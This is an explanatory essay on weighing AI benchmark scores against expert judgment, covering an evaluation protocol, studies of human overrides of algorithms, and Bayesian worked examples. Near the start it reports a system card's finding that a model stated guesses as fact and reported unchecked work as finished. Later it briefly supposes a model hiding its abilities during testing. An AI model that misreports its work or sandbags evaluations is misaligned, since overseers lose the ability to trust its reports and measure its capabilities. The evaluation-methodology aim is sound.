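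The system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026, relies less on surveys. Anthropic examined 886 everyday uses of the model and published examples of its failures. In 41 cases the model had stated an unverified guess as fact, and in 16 it had reported work as finished or checked when it wasn't. Readers can assess these examples for themselves, which they can't do with a colleague's multiple-choice answer. But Anthropic used Claude to find the problems, and the card gives no comparable failure rate for new employees.

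The main argument in the later card for Claude Mythos 5.1 is still that staff had used the model extensively and it didn't seem close to replacing them. METR's tests, which Anthropic includes in the card, support this. The model performed below expert level on the two tasks that most required judgment.

### A protocol for five judges and forty tasks

Suppose a laboratory wants to test the claim that a model working alone is about as reliable as a second-year doctoral student at the laboratory's calculations about magnets and superconductors.

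1. Write down the claim and have a sceptic add possible failures. Decide that the claim stands only if the results rule out the model being more than ten percentage points worse than the students.

2. Choose five physicists with no stake in the model who each caught at least four of five planted errors in a trial. Give them equal weight unless they have records that justify something else.

3. Draw forty tasks at random from the past year's calculations.

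4. Run the model three times on each task, in fresh conversations and without follow-up questions. Pick one of the three answers at random for the judges. Have eight students solve five tasks each with the same reference material.

5. Put all the answers in one format, under one word limit, and remove anything that identifies the source.

6. Give each task to three judges. There are ten ways to choose three judges from five, so each trio gets four tasks and each judge gets 24. With two answers per task, four extra answers containing planted errors and four repeats, that makes 56 answers per judge, or 14 hours at fifteen minutes each.

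7. Have the judges work alone. For each answer, they rate the result, the steps and the stated limits of the method, and only then decide whether the answer is sound. They also choose the better answer to each task and guess which one is the model's. They give an overall verdict on the claim after finishing all their tasks.

8. Collect everything, then let the judges discuss the tasks on which they split. Publish the ratings from before and after.

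Suppose that the majority of each trio judges the model's answer sound on 33 tasks and the student's on 29. They judge both sound on 25 tasks, only the model's on 8, only the student's on 4, and neither on 3. The model is ahead by 10 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 17, so the true difference could be from 7 points in the students' favour to 27 in the model's. The claim meets the criterion set in advance, but the laboratory can't conclude that the model is better than the students.

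The three runs could still show that the model is inconsistent. If its final results differed between runs on nine of the forty tasks, the laboratory should run any important calculation several times and have a physicist check it when the results disagree.

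## Deciding when the experts and the scores disagree

In the earlier example from Paul Meehl, a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. A physicist who distrusts a model that scored 90%, or admires one that scored 35%, is also asking a laboratory to set a number aside. The laboratory has to decide whether the physicist, too, knows a decisive fact that the number leaves out.

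### What makes an override sound

An override means setting aside the result of a formula or score in favour of an expert's judgment. The broken leg justifies one because it is a specific fact that anyone can check, the formula leaves it out, and it greatly affects whether the professor will go.

People easily underestimate how strong a fact has to be to overturn the prediction. If the professor has a 90% chance of going to the cinema, the odds are nine to one that he will go. To make staying home the better bet, a fact has to be more than nine times as likely on the Fridays when he stays home as on the Fridays when he goes. A broken leg easily meets that standard. But suppose a friend thinks the professor sounded gloomy on the phone, which is twice as likely on the Fridays when he stays home. The odds fall to nine to two, which is still an 82% chance that he will go, so the friend should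 still predict the cinema even though the gloom is real evidence against it.

A broken leg is also rare. If a fact turns up often, someone can add it to the formula and measure how much it matters. Dawes and colleagues describe a time when the psychology department at the University of Oregon stopped considering graduate applicants whose grades and test scores fell below a cut-off. Robyn Dawes secretly passed on to the admissions committee any applicant below the cut-off who seemed to have a special strength. Nobody on the committee noticed, and none of these applicants was rated highly enough to have a chance of admission. For each of them, there was someone above the cut-off with a comparable strength. This shows only that the committee would have agreed with the rule, since nobody saw how the rejected applicants would have done. But it is a good reason to compare a case with others before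 deciding that it is special.

### How well people override formulas

In the baseball experiment described earlier, people who were free to override a simple rule did worse than the rule. Larger studies of real decisions have since found much the same.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges in a large American city who saw an algorithm's recommendation before deciding whether to release a defendant. A judge who releases more people than the algorithm recommends may simply be more lenient, so they compared each judge's rate of misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests) with the rate the algorithm would have had if it had released the same share of defendants. To estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released, they used similar defendants whom other judges did release. This estimate is reasonable because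 cases went to judges more or less at random.

On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than choosing at random whom to release.

The remaining 10% beat the algorithm. They had about as much experience as the other judges and overrode the algorithm about as often for defendants who looked similar on paper, but they seem to have made better use of information that wasn't in the file. Angelova and colleagues built a second algorithm that imitated the judges' decisions using only the file. The better judges outperformed their imitations, while the worse ones did worse than theirs, as Goldberg's clinicians had. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, and the worse ones put more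 on demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing the case of someone else who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. A physicist who has just seen a chatbot make a spectacular mistake may be similarly harsh on its next answer.

Managers who hire people seem to have the same trouble. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that had begun using a test to rate applicants for routine service jobs as green, yellow or red. Managers could still hire whomever they liked. Those who more often chose a lower-rated applicant when a higher-rated one was available ended up with workers who left sooner. In the firms that recorded output, these workers didn't make up for it by producing more per hour. But the data don't include job offers, so some of these managers may have offered the job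 to a higher-rated applicant who turned it down.

*A scoping review and meta-analyses of clinical override use in structured risk* (2025) covers 21 studies of checklists that rate offenders' risk but let an assessor change the calculated level. It measures accuracy by the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher risk rating than a randomly chosen person who didn't reoffend, so guessing gives 0.5. Among offenders whose level an assessor had changed, accuracy was 0.674 before the change and 0.593 after it, a loss of nearly half of the checklists' advantage over guessing.

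Businesses get a more mixed result when they predict sales. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (2007) examined more than 60,000 forecasts at four supply-chain companies, where staff had adjusted 75% of the computer's figures. Large adjustments tended to help, while small ones made no real difference or did harm. *Judgmental adjustments of computer-based forecasts* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2024) summarises a later analysis of about 147,000 forecasts, which found that adjustments typically improved accuracy for only around half of products. Planners made poor use of relevant information and seemed to respond to irrelevant factors.

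The difference between large and small adjustments fits the broken-leg rule. Someone who doubles a forecast probably knows about a promotion that the computer's forecast omits, whereas someone who adds 3% may only be tinkering. A forecasting textbook, OTexts' *Judgmental adjustments*, advises people to adjust only when they have important information the model lacks, and to write down their reasons.

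### When skilled practitioners know better

One weakness of the rule is that skilled people can't always name the fact they are responding to. Nurses responded to signs of infection in newborn babies before they could describe them, and a hospital that ignored every warning without a stated reason would have ignored theirs. Careful interviews identified the signs, and Kahneman and Klein report that researchers later confirmed them with nurses at a second hospital and turned them into a training programme.

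A sensible hospital would respond to a vague warning by examining the baby more closely, and might start treatment if waiting was dangerous and the treatment was fairly safe. Similarly, a physicist's unexplained unease about a model is a good reason to run another test, even if it isn't enough to justify throwing out the score.

Formulas also depend on conditions that many settings don't meet. Kahneman and Klein list five: confidence that the formula includes the right variables, a reliably measurable outcome, a body of similar cases, enough benefit to justify the cost, and little chance that changing conditions will make the formula obsolete. The studies of judges, managers and parole assessors all concerned tools for predicting a measurable outcome, but the link between benchmark scores and any such outcome is usually untested.

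The evidence against overrides is therefore weaker when someone overrides a benchmark score. But the habits that spoiled the judges' overrides, such as giving too much weight to a vivid case, don't depend on how good the number was. A laboratory shouldn't assume the physicist is right merely because the benchmark is unproven.

Experts can also override the scores too rarely. Kahneman and Klein point to evidence that people who supervise an automatic system become more passive and less watchful. If everyone in a laboratory trusts the rankings on a website, nobody may notice that a reference answer is impossible.

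### Broken legs in judging AI

An expert's objection that "the reference answer is wrong" resembles the broken leg in Paul Meehl's example, a fact that justifies overriding a formula's prediction. The objection is specific, other specialists can check it by working out the answer themselves, the scoring rule doesn't account for it, and it settles whether the mark was fair. The objection "It doesn't really get it" has none of these features. Physicists found many wrong reference answers when they audited the physics benchmarks.

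| What the expert says | Is it a sound reason to override? | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| "The reference answer gives a probability above 1" | Yes, for that question | Correct the mark and check a sample of the others |
| "These problems and their solutions were online before the model's training ended" | Partly, because the model may not have learnt them | Try new problems of equal difficulty |
| "It was allowed to run code in the test, and we won't allow that" | Yes, because the score describes a different system | Run the test again without code |
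| "It doesn't really get it" | Not yet | Ask what it should therefore get wrong |
| "It thinks like my best student" | Not yet | Ask what it should therefore get right |

The last two become useful when the expert turns them into predictions. A physicist who thinks a model doesn't understand magnetism might predict that it will answer "checkerboard" for the triangular grid described earlier. If it does, others can see the failure too. If it gets the changed problems right, the physicist should be less doubtful, however strong the original feeling was.

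An expert also has to limit an override to what the new fact justifies. A broken leg changes the prediction for this Friday, not for Fridays in general. One wrong reference answer on a benchmark of 200 questions changes the score by half a percentage point. Someone who wants to discard the whole score needs to show that such errors are common by checking a random sample of the questions.

Another option is to give the experts' judgment and the scores equal weight. Dawes and colleagues quote a business study that recommended "50% model and 50% manager" because managers knew things that the model didn't include. Dawes and colleagues would rather add what the manager knows to the model. A laboratory can do this too if experts keep raising the same doubt. If physicists often complain that an AI system ignores the conditions under which a formula holds, the laboratory can score every answer on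 whether it takes those conditions into account.

### Weighing a score against a doubtful expert

When the expert can't name a fact and there isn't time for another test, the laboratory can use Bayes' rule to weigh the score against the expert's verdict. It starts with the odds that the claim is true before seeing either. For each piece of evidence, it then multiplies the odds by the probability of that evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

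For this to work, "understands" has to stand for something the laboratory can eventually check, such as solving at least 80% of its own calculations. Suppose that half of all systems meet this standard, so the starting odds are even. A high benchmark score goes to 90% of the systems that meet the standard and 50% of those that don't, which makes it 1.8 times likelier if the system understands. An expert doubts 20% of the systems that meet the standard and 60% of those that don't, so the doubt is three times likelier if the system doesn't understand. For a system with a high score and a doubtful expert:

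odds = 1 × (0.9/0.5) × (0.2/0.6) = 0.6

probability = 0.6/(1 + 0.6) = 37.5%

The same calculation is easier to follow with 200 imaginary systems. In the last row, a weaker expert doubts 40% of the systems that understand and 60% of those that don't.

| | Systems that understand | Systems that don't |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 100 |
| High score | 90 | 50 |
| High score, and the first expert doubts it | 18 | 30 |
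| High score, and the weaker expert doubts it | 36 | 30 |

With the first expert, 18 of the 48 systems understand, or 37.5%. With the weaker expert, 36 of 66 do, or about 55%. So the same disagreement can mean that a system probably understands or that it probably doesn't, depending on how good the expert is, and neither percentage is close to conclusive.

The starting odds also matter. If four out of five similar claims had turned out to be true, the first expert's doubt would leave a 71% chance that this one is true. People who disagree about a system often agree on the score and the expert's record but start from different odds, so it helps to state those odds.

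The expert's rates are hard to estimate. If they came from only ten systems of each kind, and the expert doubted two of the ten that understood and six of the ten that didn't, the true ratio of the second rate to the first could plausibly be from about 0.8 to 11. The chance that the system understands would then be between 14% and 70%. A laboratory can get more data by treating each type of problem as a separate case. For example, it could ask the expert to predict which of sixty types of calculation a model can handle, then test the model on each type.

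### If the expert saw the score first

Multiplying the two ratios assumes that, among systems that understand, the expert is no more likely to doubt one with a low score than one with a high score, and that the same is true among systems that don't. That assumption is probably false if the expert saw the score before forming an opinion.

One reason for this is what psychologists call anchoring. In an example from Kahneman and Klein, one group of people says whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000, and another says whether it costs more or less than $30,000. Both groups then estimate the average price. Their estimates can be expected to differ by as much as $35,000, half the gap between the starting figures. The high number makes people think of Mercedes and the low one makes them think of Volkswagen, but they confidently deny that the number affected them. A physicist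 who has just read "94%" may likewise more easily remember the model's best derivations.

Bail judges also respond to what they see first. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which judges received an algorithm's recommendation in some cases but not in others. Recommending leniency raised the number of lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright suggests that a recommendation changes the consequences a judge faces for deciding one way or the other. An employee may likewise feel that contradicting a famous benchmark is riskier than going along with it.

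When the expert agrees with the score, the danger is counting the same evidence twice. The first expert in the example approves of 80% of the systems that understand and 40% of those that don't, a ratio of two. If that approval is independent evidence, a high score and an approving expert together give odds of 3.6 to 1, or a 78% chance, that the system understands. If the expert is only repeating the score, the chance stays at 64%.

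When the expert doubts a system with a high score, the 37.5% figure could be too low or too high. An expert who distrusts all high scores would have doubted this system regardless, so the doubt provides no evidence and the chance is still 64%. But if an expert who usually accepts high scores doubts this one, they may have noticed something serious, and the true chance could be well below 37.5%. We can't tell from the verdict alone which kind of expert gave it.

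The simplest way to keep the score from influencing the expert is to have the expert write down a verdict before seeing it. If the model is well known, the expert may already know its score, so the organiser may also have to hide which model it is. Hiding the score isn't enough if the expert tests the model on the same sort of textbook problem that the benchmark uses, because a model that has memorised textbooks will do well on both tests whether or not it understands the material.

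### How the costs of mistakes change the rule

The discussion so far has covered only how likely it is that the system understands. Deciding how to act also depends on whether it would be worse to wrongly conclude that the system understands or to wrongly conclude that it doesn't.

Suppose the score and the expert each detect 80% of the systems that have some ability and each give a false positive for 20% of the systems that don't. If their errors are independent, the chance that both miss a system with the ability is 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, and the chance that neither gives a false positive for a system without it is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. The laboratory can act when either result is positive or only when both are.

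| Rule | Real cases caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Act on either signal | 96% | 36% |
| Act on one chosen signal and ignore the other | 80% | 20% |
| Act only on both | 64% | 4% |

Acting on either signal alone makes sense for a dangerous capability, such as helping a novice make a virus, because missing a real case could be disastrous, while a false alarm leads to unnecessary precautions. Requiring both signals makes sense when deciding whether to rely on a system, because the laboratory will then accept only 4% of the systems that can't do the work, although it will also turn away 36% of those that can.

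How much worse a miss must be than a false alarm to justify acting on either signal alone depends on how common the capability is. Suppose ten of 100 models have the dangerous capability. Acting on either signal misses 0.4 of them on average and raises about 32 false alarms. Requiring both signals misses 3.6 and raises about four false alarms. The two rules are equally good if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. Acting on either signal is better if the ratio is higher, and requiring both is better if it is lower.

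The figure of nine comes from the only case in which the rules differ, when one signal is positive and the other negative. Here, the positive signal multiplies the odds by four and the negative one divides them by four, so the chance returns to the original 10%. Precautions are then worthwhile if one miss does more harm than nine false alarms, as it clearly does for a capability that could kill many people.

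The two rules can lead to opposite decisions about the same model without contradicting each other. If a model scores highly on a virology test but virologists doubt that it understands the subject, its developer should restrict access because it might help someone make a virus, and a hospital shouldn't rely on it because it might not understand viruses well enough.

Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.5, described earlier, came close to requiring both signals before concluding that the model had a dangerous capability, because the company relied on a staff survey once an automated test could no longer rule the capability out. This is a normal way to handle a first test that raises many false alarms, but it lets through any real case that the survey misses. If the first test catches 95% of real cases and the survey catches 80% of those, the two together catch only 76%.

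All these figures are too favourable if the score and the expert tend to make the same mistakes. If they always agree, the second signal adds nothing, and both rules catch 80% with 20% false alarms. A model that hid its abilities during testing might well deceive both the score and the expert.

### A decision sequence

1. Write down the claim, the decision that depends on it, and what each kind of mistake would cost. If the claim concerns a dangerous capability and either signal is positive, take precautions now and continue with the steps below to decide whether to lift them.

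2. Check that the expert and the benchmark judged the same thing: the same version of the model, with the same tools, on the same kind of task.

3. Ask the expert for a specific fact that the score leaves out. If there is one, have someone else check it, and correct the score only as far as the fact justifies.

4. If the expert can't give such a fact, ask about particular answers, and then ask for a prediction that differs from what the score would suggest. Test it on new problems.

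5. If they still disagree or time runs out, combine them using their past records. Give little weight to an expert who has no record or who saw the score first.

6. Choose according to the costs. Require both signals before relying on the system for work that nobody will check. A lower standard is enough if a specialist will check every answer anyway.

7. Record the decision, the reason for any override, and what happened afterwards. After thirty overrides, the laboratory will have some idea whether its experts resemble the best tenth of the bail judges or the rest.

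### A high score and doubtful experts

Suppose a model scores 90% on a benchmark of problems about superconductors. A laboratory wants the model to choose which materials to make next, and each sample takes two weeks. Two physicists who tried it without knowing its score think it doesn't understand the subject.

The benchmark and the physicists had tested the same version of the model, without tools. When the laboratory asks the physicists for a specific fact, one can say only that the answers are too glib. The other, after rereading several answers, says the model applies the standard theory of superconductors even to materials whose electrons interact too strongly for the theory to hold. The benchmark contains hardly any questions about such materials.

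The laboratory can test this. The physicist writes twenty new problems about strongly interacting materials and twenty of similar difficulty about ordinary ones, and predicts that the model will get only half of the first group right. Based on its score, the model should get about 90% of both groups right. If those are the only two possibilities, each success in the first group is 1.8 times as likely at the 90% rate as at the 50% rate, while each failure is five times as likely at the 50% rate. Fifteen successes out of twenty would favour the score by about two to one, and fourteen would favour the physicist by about four to one.

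The model gets 11 right in the first group and 18 in the second. The physicist was right about strongly interacting materials, and the score was a fair guide to the others. The laboratory therefore lets the model choose among ordinary materials and has a physicist select the rest. It also adds the type of material to its records for every future prediction, so that nobody has to rediscover the problem. The glibness that the first physicist complained about has still not led to any failed prediction, so it doesn't affect the decision.

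### A low score and impressed experts

Suppose another model scores 35% on a benchmark of 120 research calculations, but two physicists who have used it for months say it is excellent. The laboratory wants to use it for calculations that nobody will repeat.

The physicists had let the model run code, which was not allowed on the benchmark. With code allowed, the model's score rises from 42 correct answers to 54, which is 45% of the questions and still far from excellent.

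When asked for specific facts, the physicists identify six questions whose reference answers they think are wrong, and another specialist agrees about all six. Correcting them adds only five percentage points, and the correction is again one-sided. The laboratory therefore starts again from the 54 correct answers and has independent experts run the two-sided audit described earlier on a random third of the passes and a random third of the failures.

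| Experts' verdict | Of 18 passes | Of 22 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 17 | 12 |
| Model wrong | 0 | 6 |
| Question unusable | 1 | 4 |

Multiplying by three gives about 87 right answers out of 105 usable questions, or 83%, with a margin of error of roughly ten points. The corrected score matches the physicists' judgment, so the laboratory has the two positive signals it wanted. The signals aren't quite independent, because the physicists' complaint prompted the audit, but the experts who did the checking had no part in that complaint.

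Even so, the model is wrong on about one usable question in six. That may be too many for calculations that nobody will repeat, so the laboratory uses the model only where a wrong result would soon show up in an experiment.

If the benchmark had tested whether the model could help someone make a virus, and two virologists had been impressed despite the low score, the model's developer should have restricted access on the day they reported, without waiting for the audit. It should then have used the audit to decide whether to lift the restriction.
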